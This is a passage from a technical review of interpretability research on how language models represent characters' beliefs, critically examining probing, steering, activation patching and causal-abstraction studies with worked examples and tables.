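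Bortoletto and colleagues added two controls against memorisation. A probe on Llama 2 70B has up to 16,385 parameters, while BigToM has only 200 story templates, so the probe can fit its training texts perfectly even if the labels are meaningless.

In one control, they shuffled the labels and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to chance, which they take as evidence that the original probes had found real structure. However, no probe can predict shuffled labels on new texts better than chance, so one that had memorised its training data would also have scored 50%. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks for probes in 2019, avoided this problem by giving each word a fixed random label. A probe that memorised the label of "cup" in training would then get "cup" right in the test, so high accuracy on the random labels would reveal memorisation.

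In the other, more informative control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which they varied most. A small number of directions generally preserved most of the accuracy. A probe with fewer weights can memorise less, so this supports their conclusion. It also suggests that the belief information is sparse, in that it occupies few directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

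Neither control explains why, in the early layers, probes for the character's label did worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a probe that has learned only noise should score 50%. A more specific explanation is that the test set contained near-copies of training texts. The two versions of Noor's story differ only in whether she sees the swap, so their early-layer activations are almost identical. Yet her label for "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is true in one version and false in the other. A probe that memorised the label for one version in training would give the other the same label in the test, and be wrong.

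If this happened, the published accuracies are probably too low for characters' beliefs and too high for the reader's label. The reader's label is the same in both versions, so memorising one version gives the right answer for the other. Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the split would show whether it did.

Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the prompt. Accuracy on the character's label generally fell when they put ten random tokens before the statement, and it also fell when they specified that the statement was about the end of the story. Adding an irrelevant statement from another story lowered it in every model. Accuracy on the reader's label stayed at about 95% or above throughout. They conclude that models' representations of the facts are robust but their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

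The tests may explain part of this contrast. The reader's label should survive such changes if the statement contains an easy cue for it. In the paper's example of an irrelevant statement, "The water valve is closed" comes last, so the probe reads the activation at the end of that sentence. The model may still encode Noor's belief at an earlier token. Adding a sentence about what Noor believed before the swap raised accuracy, but that sentence gives part of the answer.

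### Steering, and what a higher score can mean

A probe only reads activations. To find out whether they affect the answers, researchers add a vector to them while the model runs, which is called steering. Zhu and colleagues chose the heads with the most accurate probes (16 of them in Mistral) and added the following to each head's output:

α σ θ

Here θ is a direction taken from the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. They then asked the model two-option questions, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. The "both" columns below give the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

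| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Character believes it | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Reader rejects it | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Character believes it and it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

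The direction that best predicts the character's belief had almost no effect on the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overpowered it, but the model may not use this direction at all.

The direction in the last row comes from a probe that predicts both labels at once, and it changed the answers a lot. But whenever the character believes a false statement, that statement describes the original state, so this vector may just push the model towards the original state, whatever the character saw. Consistent with this, accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues got the same trade-off when they added their vector for the verb "thinks". In DeepSeek, the share of scenarios with both versions right hardly changed.

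In Mistral that share nearly doubled, but an equal push toward "blue" in both stories can produce this without any improvement in reasoning. Suppose the log odds of "blue" against "red" are −0.5 when Anna leaves and −3 when she stays, so the model answers "red" both times. Adding 1.5 to each gives +1 and −1.5, and both answers are now right, even though the push contained no information about what Anna saw. The model already had that information, but its preference for the true colour kept it from changing the answer. So the Mistral result is decent evidence that the model registers what characters see, but it doesn't show that the added vector represents a belief.

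Steering left Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, practically unchanged at 57.7%, so the vector did not disrupt the model's general performance. Steering also raised accuracy on false-belief questions in ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, although pushing answers towards the object's original location would also help on those questions.

### What activation editing repaired

Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method, contrastive activation addition. For each story in a training set, they took the residual activations for the right answer and subtracted those for the wrong one. The average of these differences is the steering vector:

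v = (1/N) Σ [a(story, right answer) − a(story, wrong answer)]

They added v, multiplied by a chosen strength, at one layer while the model processed its answer. Scores rose for all 12 models, often by a lot. The table gives six of the models' results on the belief questions.

| Model | Before: true belief | False belief | Both | After: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
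| Pythia 12B | 44% | 44% | 44% | 54% | 64% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 44% | 44% | 66% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56% | 56% | 55% | 70% | 72% | 57% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52% | 44% | 35% | 85% | 88% | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 84% | 56% | 47% | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 87% | 78% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The steering layer and strength often differ between columns. For example, Llama 2 7B gets 66% on true beliefs with a vector added at layer 11 and 71% on false beliefs with one added at layer 31, so no single version of the steered model achieved both scores. "Both" is the fairer measure, and it rose by only two points for the 7B chat model.

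The recurring 44% is also suspicious. Llama 2 7B and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% in every column, on these questions and two other kinds. Models that were responding to the stories would not tie like this, so these models were probably choosing the same option, "a" or "b", every time. When Bortoletto and colleagues steered them with Zhu and colleagues' method, most of the scores changed to exactly 54%, as if the models had switched to the other letter. For the Pythia base models this took a steering strength of 20 standard deviations, which probably produces activations unlike those from any story. The gains in base models with seven billion parameters or fewer are therefore poor evidence that steering improved how the models handle beliefs.

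Llama 2 13B chat gives the best evidence of a real repair. With the same layer and strength, its accuracy rose on both true and false beliefs, which a push towards the old or new state can't cause. The vector may make the model take the character's perspective. However, the positive examples were all right answers and the negative examples were all wrong ones, so v might instead represent something like "this answer fits the text", which would help with any reading question.

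Questions that don't involve a missed change could distinguish these explanations. Bortoletto and colleagues report such a control, in which an irrelevant event replaces the swap, but its before-and-after scores are identical to the true-belief scores for all 12 models. This looks like a copying error, and either way the control adds no independent evidence.

The results on other questions slightly favour the "fits the text" interpretation. Bortoletto and colleagues applied their belief vector to questions where the model must infer a character's belief from the character's actions. The share of scenarios in which the 13B chat model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 87%. These questions have the same answer options as the questions used to build the vector, such as "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". When the model instead had to predict the character's actions,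 with differently worded options, the share rose only from 38% to 54%.

### Two newer attempts

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied contrastive activation addition to Gemma-3-4B. They built the steering vectors from 752 BigToM examples and tested the model on 1,000 false-belief questions. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Since 217 answers changed from wrong to right, about 75 must have changed from right to wrong.

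The steered model still scored below 50%, the level expected from guessing. The unsteered model favoured the wrong answer, so any disturbance that made its choices more random would have raised the score towards 50%. Chulo and Joshi report no results for a random vector, which would test this explanation, or for true-belief questions, which would show whether the vector merely favours the original state. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that Gemma-3-4B represents beliefs.

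Chulo and Joshi also make the bolder claim that emotional processing is what improves the answers. They trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving an emotion or questioning an assumption, on short texts that Gemma had written. Under steering, the probes for perceiving and valuing emotions became more active, and those for questioning and analysis became less active. But adding v to an activation with strength α changes the score of any probe with weights w by α(w · v) at that layer, whatever the story is about, so some of the 45 probes were bound to go up and others down. To show that emotional processing causes the improvement, they would have to block the emotional change and find that the improvement disappears.

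Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on dialogues instead of false-belief stories. In one set, two campers negotiate over food, water and firewood, and in the other, one person tries to persuade another. They ran two copies of a model. They gave the dialogue to the first copy, inserted its activations from one layer into the second, and asked that copy questions about what the speakers believed, wanted and intended.

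The second copy did best with activations from early layers. With layer 2 of Llama 3, it identified the first camper's desires 40.8% of the time, against a baseline of 39.8%. With layer 24, it did so only 2.4% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that theory-of-mind information is mainly in the early layers. But early activations are still close to the words, and the second copy is a complete language model that can infer the desires from the text. Its success may show only that layer 2 preserves the text of the dialogue. Simple probes are supposed to avoid this problem.

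Li and colleagues then trained small add-on matrices in the early layers of the first copy so that the second copy would give the correct answers. Accuracy from layer 24 rose to 51.5%. This method is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector, and training on the correct labels can add new information to the activations, so the result can't show that the original model had represented the speakers' mental states.

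The trained models wrote better dialogue. On negotiations, human judges scored Llama 3's theory-of-mind reasoning at 0.485 after training, up from 0.165, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the scoring guide, accurate responses with explicit wording such as "You believe that..." get full marks and responses with no psychological phrasing get zero, so part of the gain may be a change of style. The judges also scored negotiation strategy higher (0.595, up from 0.460), and wording alone explains that gain less easily. CoSToM may well be a useful training method, but it provides little evidence about where a model tracks beliefs.

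### From decodable to used

A successful probe shows that a belief can be decoded, but not that the model uses the information, which was the first condition for a theory-of-mind circuit. The model could still answer by copying the last colour.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, draw a similar line for models' knowledge of the physical world. In a weak sense, a model has a world model if a probe can decode the state of the world from its activations. In a strong sense, the model must also use that information, keep it consistent and apply it in new situations. On beliefs, they take the steering experiments by Zhu and colleagues as a sign that the representations matter causally. That goes a little too far for a direction that may just favour the original state, and the direction for the character's belief on its own did nothing.

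Better controls can narrow the gap. A steering vector should outperform random vectors of the same size, and a single setting should improve both true-belief and false-belief answers without improving answers to ordinary reading questions. Removing the direction would be more informative than adding it because removal would also test the specificity condition, but none of the steering studies above reports this experiment.

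Activation patching is a stronger test than steering because the inserted activation comes from the model's own run on another story, so it has a realistic size and a known meaning. Even perfect decoding can't replace such a test. Steele and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish belief from reality without error, but the information it read lay outside the subspace that controlled the answer.

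## How is a circuit traced, and when does the tracing mislead?

Activation patching starts with two stories that are as alike as possible but have different answers. A researcher runs the model on both, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and measures how far the answer moves. For the cup, a suitable pair would be:

- "Anna paints the cup blue. Anna leaves while Ben repaints it red. Anna thinks the cup is"
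- "Anna paints the cup blue. Anna watches while Ben repaints it red. Anna thinks the cup is"

The right answer is "blue" for the first story and "red" for the second. Researchers call the first text clean and the second corrupted, although both stories here make sense. The colours appear in the same places in both, so a component that responds only to their order behaves identically in both runs and the search doesn't select it. The two verbs should also have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

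The choice of pair determines which components patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these two finds components that process the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because both texts need those equally. Likewise, patching between the cup pair does not find the components that establish that the answer is a colour or that the question concerns a belief. To find the components that respond to the question, the researcher needs another pair, with the same story followed by "Anna thinks the cup is" in one text and "In fact the cup is" in the other.

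The usual measure is the logit difference between "blue" and "red". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. Probabilities are less suitable because they exaggerate the effect of whichever component moves the answer from unlikely to likely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

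### Patching one component at a time

The researcher runs the model on the clean story and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted story, and then runs the corrupted story again with one clean activation in place of its own. Writing LD for the logit difference,

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3.0 for the clean story, −2.0 for the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch. Then

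recovery = (1.5 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.70

so this one activation restores 70% of the difference between the two stories.

A patch can also raise the score by disrupting the model. If the model no longer prefers either colour, the logit difference goes from −2.0 to 0, and the formula gives a recovery of 0.40. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. A patch that carries information about Anna should raise the logit for "blue", whereas one that only disrupts the corrupted run will mostly lower the logit for "red".

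The researcher usually starts by patching the residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. Before the first layer, only the verb's position can have an effect, because it holds the only token that differs. Patching it amounts to swapping the word back, so recovery is exactly 1. After the last layer, only the final position matters, and recovery there is again 1. Patching the layers in between shows the route information takes from the verb to the answer, perhaps by way of the colour words. The researcher then patches individual heads and MLP layers along that route.

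So far the patches restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back. A researcher can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose the answer depends on two heads, A and B:

| How A and B contribute | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
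|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | no effect | the answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | the answer returns | no effect |

A thorough search both restores and corrupts activations, because either test alone can miss heads in the circuit. When head A carries the information that Anna left and head B carries the earlier colour, a search that only restores activations may miss both heads. A search that only corrupts activations may miss them if they carry the same information.

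Searches of this kind take many runs. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, and the cup story has about 20 tokens, so patching every head at every position takes nearly 16,000 runs for a single pair. Attribution patching approximates all of them with one run on each story and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. For an activation a,

estimated effect = (a clean − a corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a

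The gradient ∂LD/∂a is the rate at which the logit difference changes as *a* changes. The estimate assumes this rate stays constant from the corrupted value to the clean one. It often doesn't, so the method is better for shortlisting candidates than for measuring their effects. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ranked individual MLP neurons this way and then measured the real effects of the top 300.

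### Following paths and testing the whole set

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so it can't show which component passes information to which. In path patching, the researcher changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs unchanged. If head A affects the answer only through head B, patching the path from A to B should have nearly the same effect as patching A itself, and patching the direct path from A to the output should have none.

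In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced a chain of this kind in CodeLlama-13B. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, adds an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Heads in the late layers attend to the right object and raise its logit. Where they attend depends on heads in the middle layers, which read the box number in the question. Those heads depend on others that connect this number to its earlier mention, where another group has stored the object's position. No character in this task holds beliefs about the boxes, but a circuit for Anna's belief would need the same kind of account, with a separate experiment for each link.

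Once a candidate set is complete, the researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In the form that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2,

faithfulness = LD with only the circuit intact / LD of the full model

If the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the circuit alone has 2.4 (again invented), faithfulness is 80%. The recovery formula would give 88% for the same result, because it measures from the corrupted value of −2.0 instead of zero. Scores from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

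An 80% score also needs a baseline. The researcher can draw many random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers, ablate the other heads each time, and compute the same score. If the random sets keep 5%, the circuit's 80% is a good result. If they keep 60%, perhaps because the MLP layers were left running, most of the circuit's score doesn't depend on which heads were chosen. Ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model should disrupt the answer about Anna's belief and, if the circuit meets the specificity condition, leave the answer about the cup intact.

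The stories in this final test should vary widely. The original pair differs in a single verb, so a component that only detects the word "leaves" would pass every earlier test. Stories in which Anna is asleep, looks out of the window or hears about the repainting by telephone would reveal such a component.

### Testing an algorithm

Identifying the important heads doesn't explain what they compute. Researchers can test a proposed explanation using causal abstraction. They write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, a small diagram of variables in which each is calculated from earlier ones, and check whether changing a variable in the diagram has the same effect as changing the corresponding activation in the network.

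For the cup, the causal model could have three inner variables: the colour that Anna painted, the colour that Ben painted, and whether Anna saw him do it. A fourth variable, the colour she believes the cup to be, equals Ben's colour if she saw and her own if she didn't. Now take two stories with different colours:

- Base story: Anna paints the cup blue and leaves while Ben repaints it red.
- Donor story: Anna paints the cup green and watches while Ben repaints it yellow.

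The researcher copies an activation from the donor run into the base run. The causal model predicts a different answer for each variable the activation could carry.

| What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer in the base story |
|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on the answer | blue |
| The colour that Anna painted | green |
| The colour that Anna believes the cup to be | yellow |
| Whether Anna saw the repainting | red |

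The most informative result would be "red", because it is the wrong answer to the base story and does not occur in the donor, so copying the donor's answer can't produce it. Prakash and colleagues design some of their swaps this way, so that the predicted output matches neither story's answer. However, a damaged model that repeats the last colour mentioned would also output "red" here, so the order of the clauses has to vary.

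Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. A network that agrees with the causal model in 72 of 80 swaps scores 90%. Prakash and colleagues computed their scores on 80 stories per experiment, all of which the network had already answered correctly. This is reasonable for studying how a network succeeds, but the scores don't describe what happens when it fails. A high score also doesn't establish where in the network each variable sits, which depends on a separate assignment of parts to variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) draws this distinction formally.

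### Finding a subspace

Copying a whole residual vector moves everything in it at once, including Anna's whereabouts, the colours and the grammar of the sentence. To isolate one variable, researchers look for a small subspace and copy only that part:

new vector = base + P (donor − base)

Here P is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector along k chosen directions and discards the rest. Distributed alignment search learns these directions through training. It starts from random directions, makes the swap, compares the network's answer with the causal model's prediction, and adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.

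Steele and colleagues use this method to find their eight-dimensional subspaces. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual vector has 3,584 coordinates, so eight directions have 28,672 adjustable numbers. A search over that many numbers can fit accidental patterns in the training stories, so the team reports scores on held-out items and compares them with the effect of random subspaces.

Learned binary masks give the search less freedom because the researcher first fixes a set of directions, usually those along which the activations vary most, and learns only which of them to swap. Tang and colleagues give each direction a mask value m between 0 and 1, and train these values to raise the logit of the predicted answer, with a penalty proportional to Σm to keep the number of directions small. Prakash and colleagues use a similar method. A mask can select from the given directions but can't rotate them to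 suit the objective, so it needs many directions to capture a variable that lies at an angle to them.

### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues disabled GPT-2's name movers, other heads took over their function. Such backups make important heads look dispensable in an ablation experiment. This is a particular problem for belief circuits, because the specificity condition depends on a null result. If ablating a head leaves answers about the cup's real colour unchanged, a researcher may conclude that the head is specific to beliefs, when in fact a backup has preserved those answers.

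Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is usually incomplete. They cite a measurement by Thomas McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves 30% for an experiment to detect. This is less reassuring for GPT-2, where the logit difference fell by only 5%. It is better to run the restoring test as well, because it can find a component even when another would have done the same job. The researcher can also ablate the main heads, see which others become more active, and then ablate both groups together.

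### Faithfulness depends on how one ablates

To ablate a head, the researcher replaces its output, most simply with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resampling uses its output on a different text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter by rescoring known circuits, including the one in GPT-2.

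Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections between components, which matches the claimed circuit more closely, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position lowered them further, with some combinations of methods scoring below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points.

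The circuit could still be real despite these results. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, including whatever helps the model predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation keeps that part, which is the same in every sentence, and removes only what varies. The researchers support their argument with tiny transformers built to run a specified program, so the true circuit is known. Three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly when the researchers used the same type of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, but failed when the types differed.

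Two ways of ablating the same neurons can give different results, as Yavuz found when testing Qwen3-0.6B on two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal did the most harm. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so they probably supplied something every answer needed rather than information about a particular capital.

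A random baseline would not have revealed this mistake. The equivalent mistake for beliefs would be to find units that the model needs to answer every "Anna thinks" question and conclude that they store Anna's belief. The appropriate ablation for the cup story replaces each activation with its value from the matching story in which Anna watched, which removes only what differs between the two stories.

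### Several circuits can fit equally well

Speaking of "the circuit for false belief" assumes that there is only one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate circuit. They found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. Several algorithms also achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and the same algorithm could be matched to several subspaces of the network with equal accuracy.

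Those networks were toys, but Yavuz found something similar in ordinary small models. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") in 28 of 32 cases across Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone. Such separate subsets were less common when the model was confident of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "confident" after seeing some results.

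Circuits also change when the researcher draws a new sample of texts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits traced in four GPT-2 and Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using separate samples of 1,000 sentences each. A standard gradient method, EAP-IG, gives noticeably different circuits for different samples, and a modified version reduces the variation. Different sentence templates for the same task also activate distinct circuits, so a circuit averaged over templates may not describe any of them well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes sampling error from instability caused by the researcher's choice of comparison texts and settings. A larger sample does not reduce that instability.

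The instability matters less for claims about directions. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports two searches in Gemma-2-2B with different samples of examples. The overlap between the circuits' connections (the number shared divided by the number in either) was 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another, yet the steering vectors computed from the two circuits were almost parallel, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.97. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in both Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama-13B. The heads that bind an object to its box when the text first describes the boxes are mostly different from those that do so after a "put" instruction, but both sets pass on the object's position through the same subspaces. A claim about what a subspace carries may therefore replicate where a list of heads would not.

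*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a more stable search method, which keeps a component only if it is selected often enough under many random deletions. Circuits from 40 repetitions had an average overlap of 0.97, but the tests used image classifiers, not language models. A method that always returns the same circuit could also still miss an equally good one.

All these repetitions use the same trained network. A harder test would be to train the network from a different random starting point and look for the same circuit, but nobody seems to have done this for beliefs. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues published fifty training runs of small Pythia models in 2025, which would be ideal for this test, but Pythia models don't take account of what characters see. Replication across model families is more practical, and Steele and colleagues repeat their main experiments in Qwen2.5, Mistral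 and OLMo 2. Such a replication can support claims about a mechanism's general design but not about which particular heads are involved, since head 12 in one model has no counterpart in another.

### Subspaces that work through unused pathways

Swapping a subspace's value between inputs can flip the model's answer every time, even when the subspace isn't part of the model's own mechanism. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Suppose one direction in the activations distinguishes two kinds of input but doesn't affect the output, and another affects the output but doesn't distinguish the inputs. A search can choose a direction halfway between them. Swapping the value along this diagonal turns the inputs' difference along the first direction into a change along the second, which affects the output.

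As a simple example from the cup story, suppose the activation at one token and layer has two coordinates, u and v. The coordinate u is −1 if Anna left and +1 if she watched, but later layers don't use it. Raising v makes the answer "red" more likely, but v is 0 in both stories because the model computes Anna's belief elsewhere. The activation is therefore (−1, 0) in the base story and (+1, 0) in the donor.

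| Direction swapped | Base activation after the swap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | (+1, 0) | none |
| v alone | (−1, 0) | none |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | pushes the answer towards "red" |

The diagonal swap behaves as if it carried Anna's belief, so the researcher would place the mechanism at a token where the model does no such computation. Sutter and colleagues looked for such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and found them in both. Their experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations of standard distributed alignment search, but they argue that rotations can also mislead.

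Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion, in which the second direction is normally dormant and becomes active only under the patch. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that involves directions the model doesn't use. This is fair, since a search may well return a genuine direction with an unused part mixed in, and the swap would still change the right variable. But the reply doesn't cover the diagonal direction above, where the part that distinguishes the stories is unrelated to the part that changes the answer.

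Removing the subspace during a normal run, as Steele and colleagues do with theirs, would not expose the parasite in this example. Taking the diagonal out of (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which pushes the answer towards "red" although Anna left, and taking it out of (+1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which pushes the answer towards "blue" although she watched. Both answers get worse, just as they would if the model had relied on the diagonal. A more informative test is to estimate v from the gradient of the logit difference and check whether it differs between the two stories before any patch, as a variable that the model really uses at that point should.

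Another control is to run the same search for a rule that the model certainly doesn't follow, such as that Anna names Ben's colour whenever the cup stands on a shelf. If the search finds a subspace for this rule as easily as for the belief, then finding one for the belief is little evidence that the model uses it to track beliefs. This control adapts to patching the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes.

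### Maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise the most general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

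Two of the assumptions do most of the work. No two inputs may produce the same activations, so each activation vector identifies the whole text, and every layer must have some activation vector that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then read off the text, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply a vector that makes the network give that answer. The map itself runs the algorithm. (The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, and that the network solves the task.)

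Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object identification task. Flexible maps reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. Their accuracy was also high in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. By the usual standard, all these models would count as running an algorithm that they do not run.

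The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and the experiments give some reason to trust linear maps more. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, their accuracy rose roughly in step with its performance, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100% from the start. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore recommends linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the model stores the variable linearly.

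Whether models store beliefs linearly is an open question. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. But most searches have used linear methods, which would not have found one. Steele and colleagues keep their maps linear, subtract the effect of random subspaces, and base their interpretation on results that the search did not optimise, such as whether a subspace trained on one kind of question also controls another. The last of these safeguards is the most persuasive, though a subspace that pushes answers towards "red" without representing a belief might do so whatever the question is.

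### Controls for a belief circuit

A claim to have found a belief circuit should come with the following:

- accuracy on true-belief and false-belief stories before any intervention, with the order of the colours varied;
- both restoring and corrupting patches, with separate logits for the two answers;
- the exact type and position of each ablation, and the spread of scores across stories as well as the average;
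- a comparison with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and with swaps between stories that differ in wording but not in what Anna saw;
- the effect of the same intervention on questions about the cup itself;
- the overlap between circuits from separate samples of stories and from different templates;
- for a learned subspace, tests on new names, objects and templates, and the same search on an untrained copy of the model and for an arbitrary rule.

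## How does a model retrieve what a character believes?

The best-supported answer is that the model numbers the characters, objects and states in a story by order of mention, then uses the numbers to find the right word. Prakash and colleagues presented the evidence at ICLR 2026. They worked mostly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only small model of the three. Their account explains well how a model retrieves what a character knows about an object, but explains less well how it takes account of what the character saw.

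### The stories

Patching needs pairs of stories that differ in one respect, and existing benchmarks rarely provide them. In one BigToM story, for example, somebody opens a gate and lets water through, so the flood later in the story would make no sense if the gate stayed shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own dataset, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers.

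In the no-visibility condition, neither character knows what the other did. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but the right answer to what Bob believes it contains is "unknown". In the explicit-visibility condition, two more sentences state who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer for Bob becomes "coffee".

These stories are easier than the false-belief task in two ways. First, the prompt states that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. Second, nobody refills a container, so a character either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it, and nobody has a false belief. The model must still distinguish what Bob knows from what the cup contains, but it never has to choose between an outdated value and a current one.

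Even so, most of the smaller models that Prakash and colleagues tried did badly. The table shows some of their results, averaged over ten runs of 100 stories.

| Model | No visibility | Explicit visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 52.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
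| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

The last three are the only models that scored above 80% in both conditions, which is why Prakash and colleagues chose them.

### What a lookback is

Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant puts the same number on a hanger and on the customer's ticket, and the customer later uses the ticket to get the coat. A lookback has four parts:

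- The **source** is a piece of reference information, such as a code for "second character" (the number).
- The **address** is a copy of the source at an earlier token (the tag on the hanger).
- The **payload** is the information stored at that token alongside the address (the coat).
- The **pointer** is another copy of the source, at a later token that needs the payload (the ticket).

Attention heads match the pointer to the address. Because the two are copies of the same code, a head with a suitable W_QK gives a high score to the token that holds the address, then copies the payload to the later token through W_OV.

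This arrangement is a plausible result of training. A model processes the story before the question, so at the word "coffee" it can't predict whether the question will be about Carla, the bottle or the weather. Storing labelled information at "coffee" and retrieving it when needed is more efficient than sending every fact to every later token.

### One story, step by step

In one story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers as follows.

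1. It gives each character, object and drink a code for its place in the order of mention. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. These codes are called ordering IDs, a term from earlier work by Qin Dai and colleagues.
2. At the token "coffee", it stores the codes for the second character and the second object together with the code for the second drink. At "beer" it does the same with the three codes for "first".
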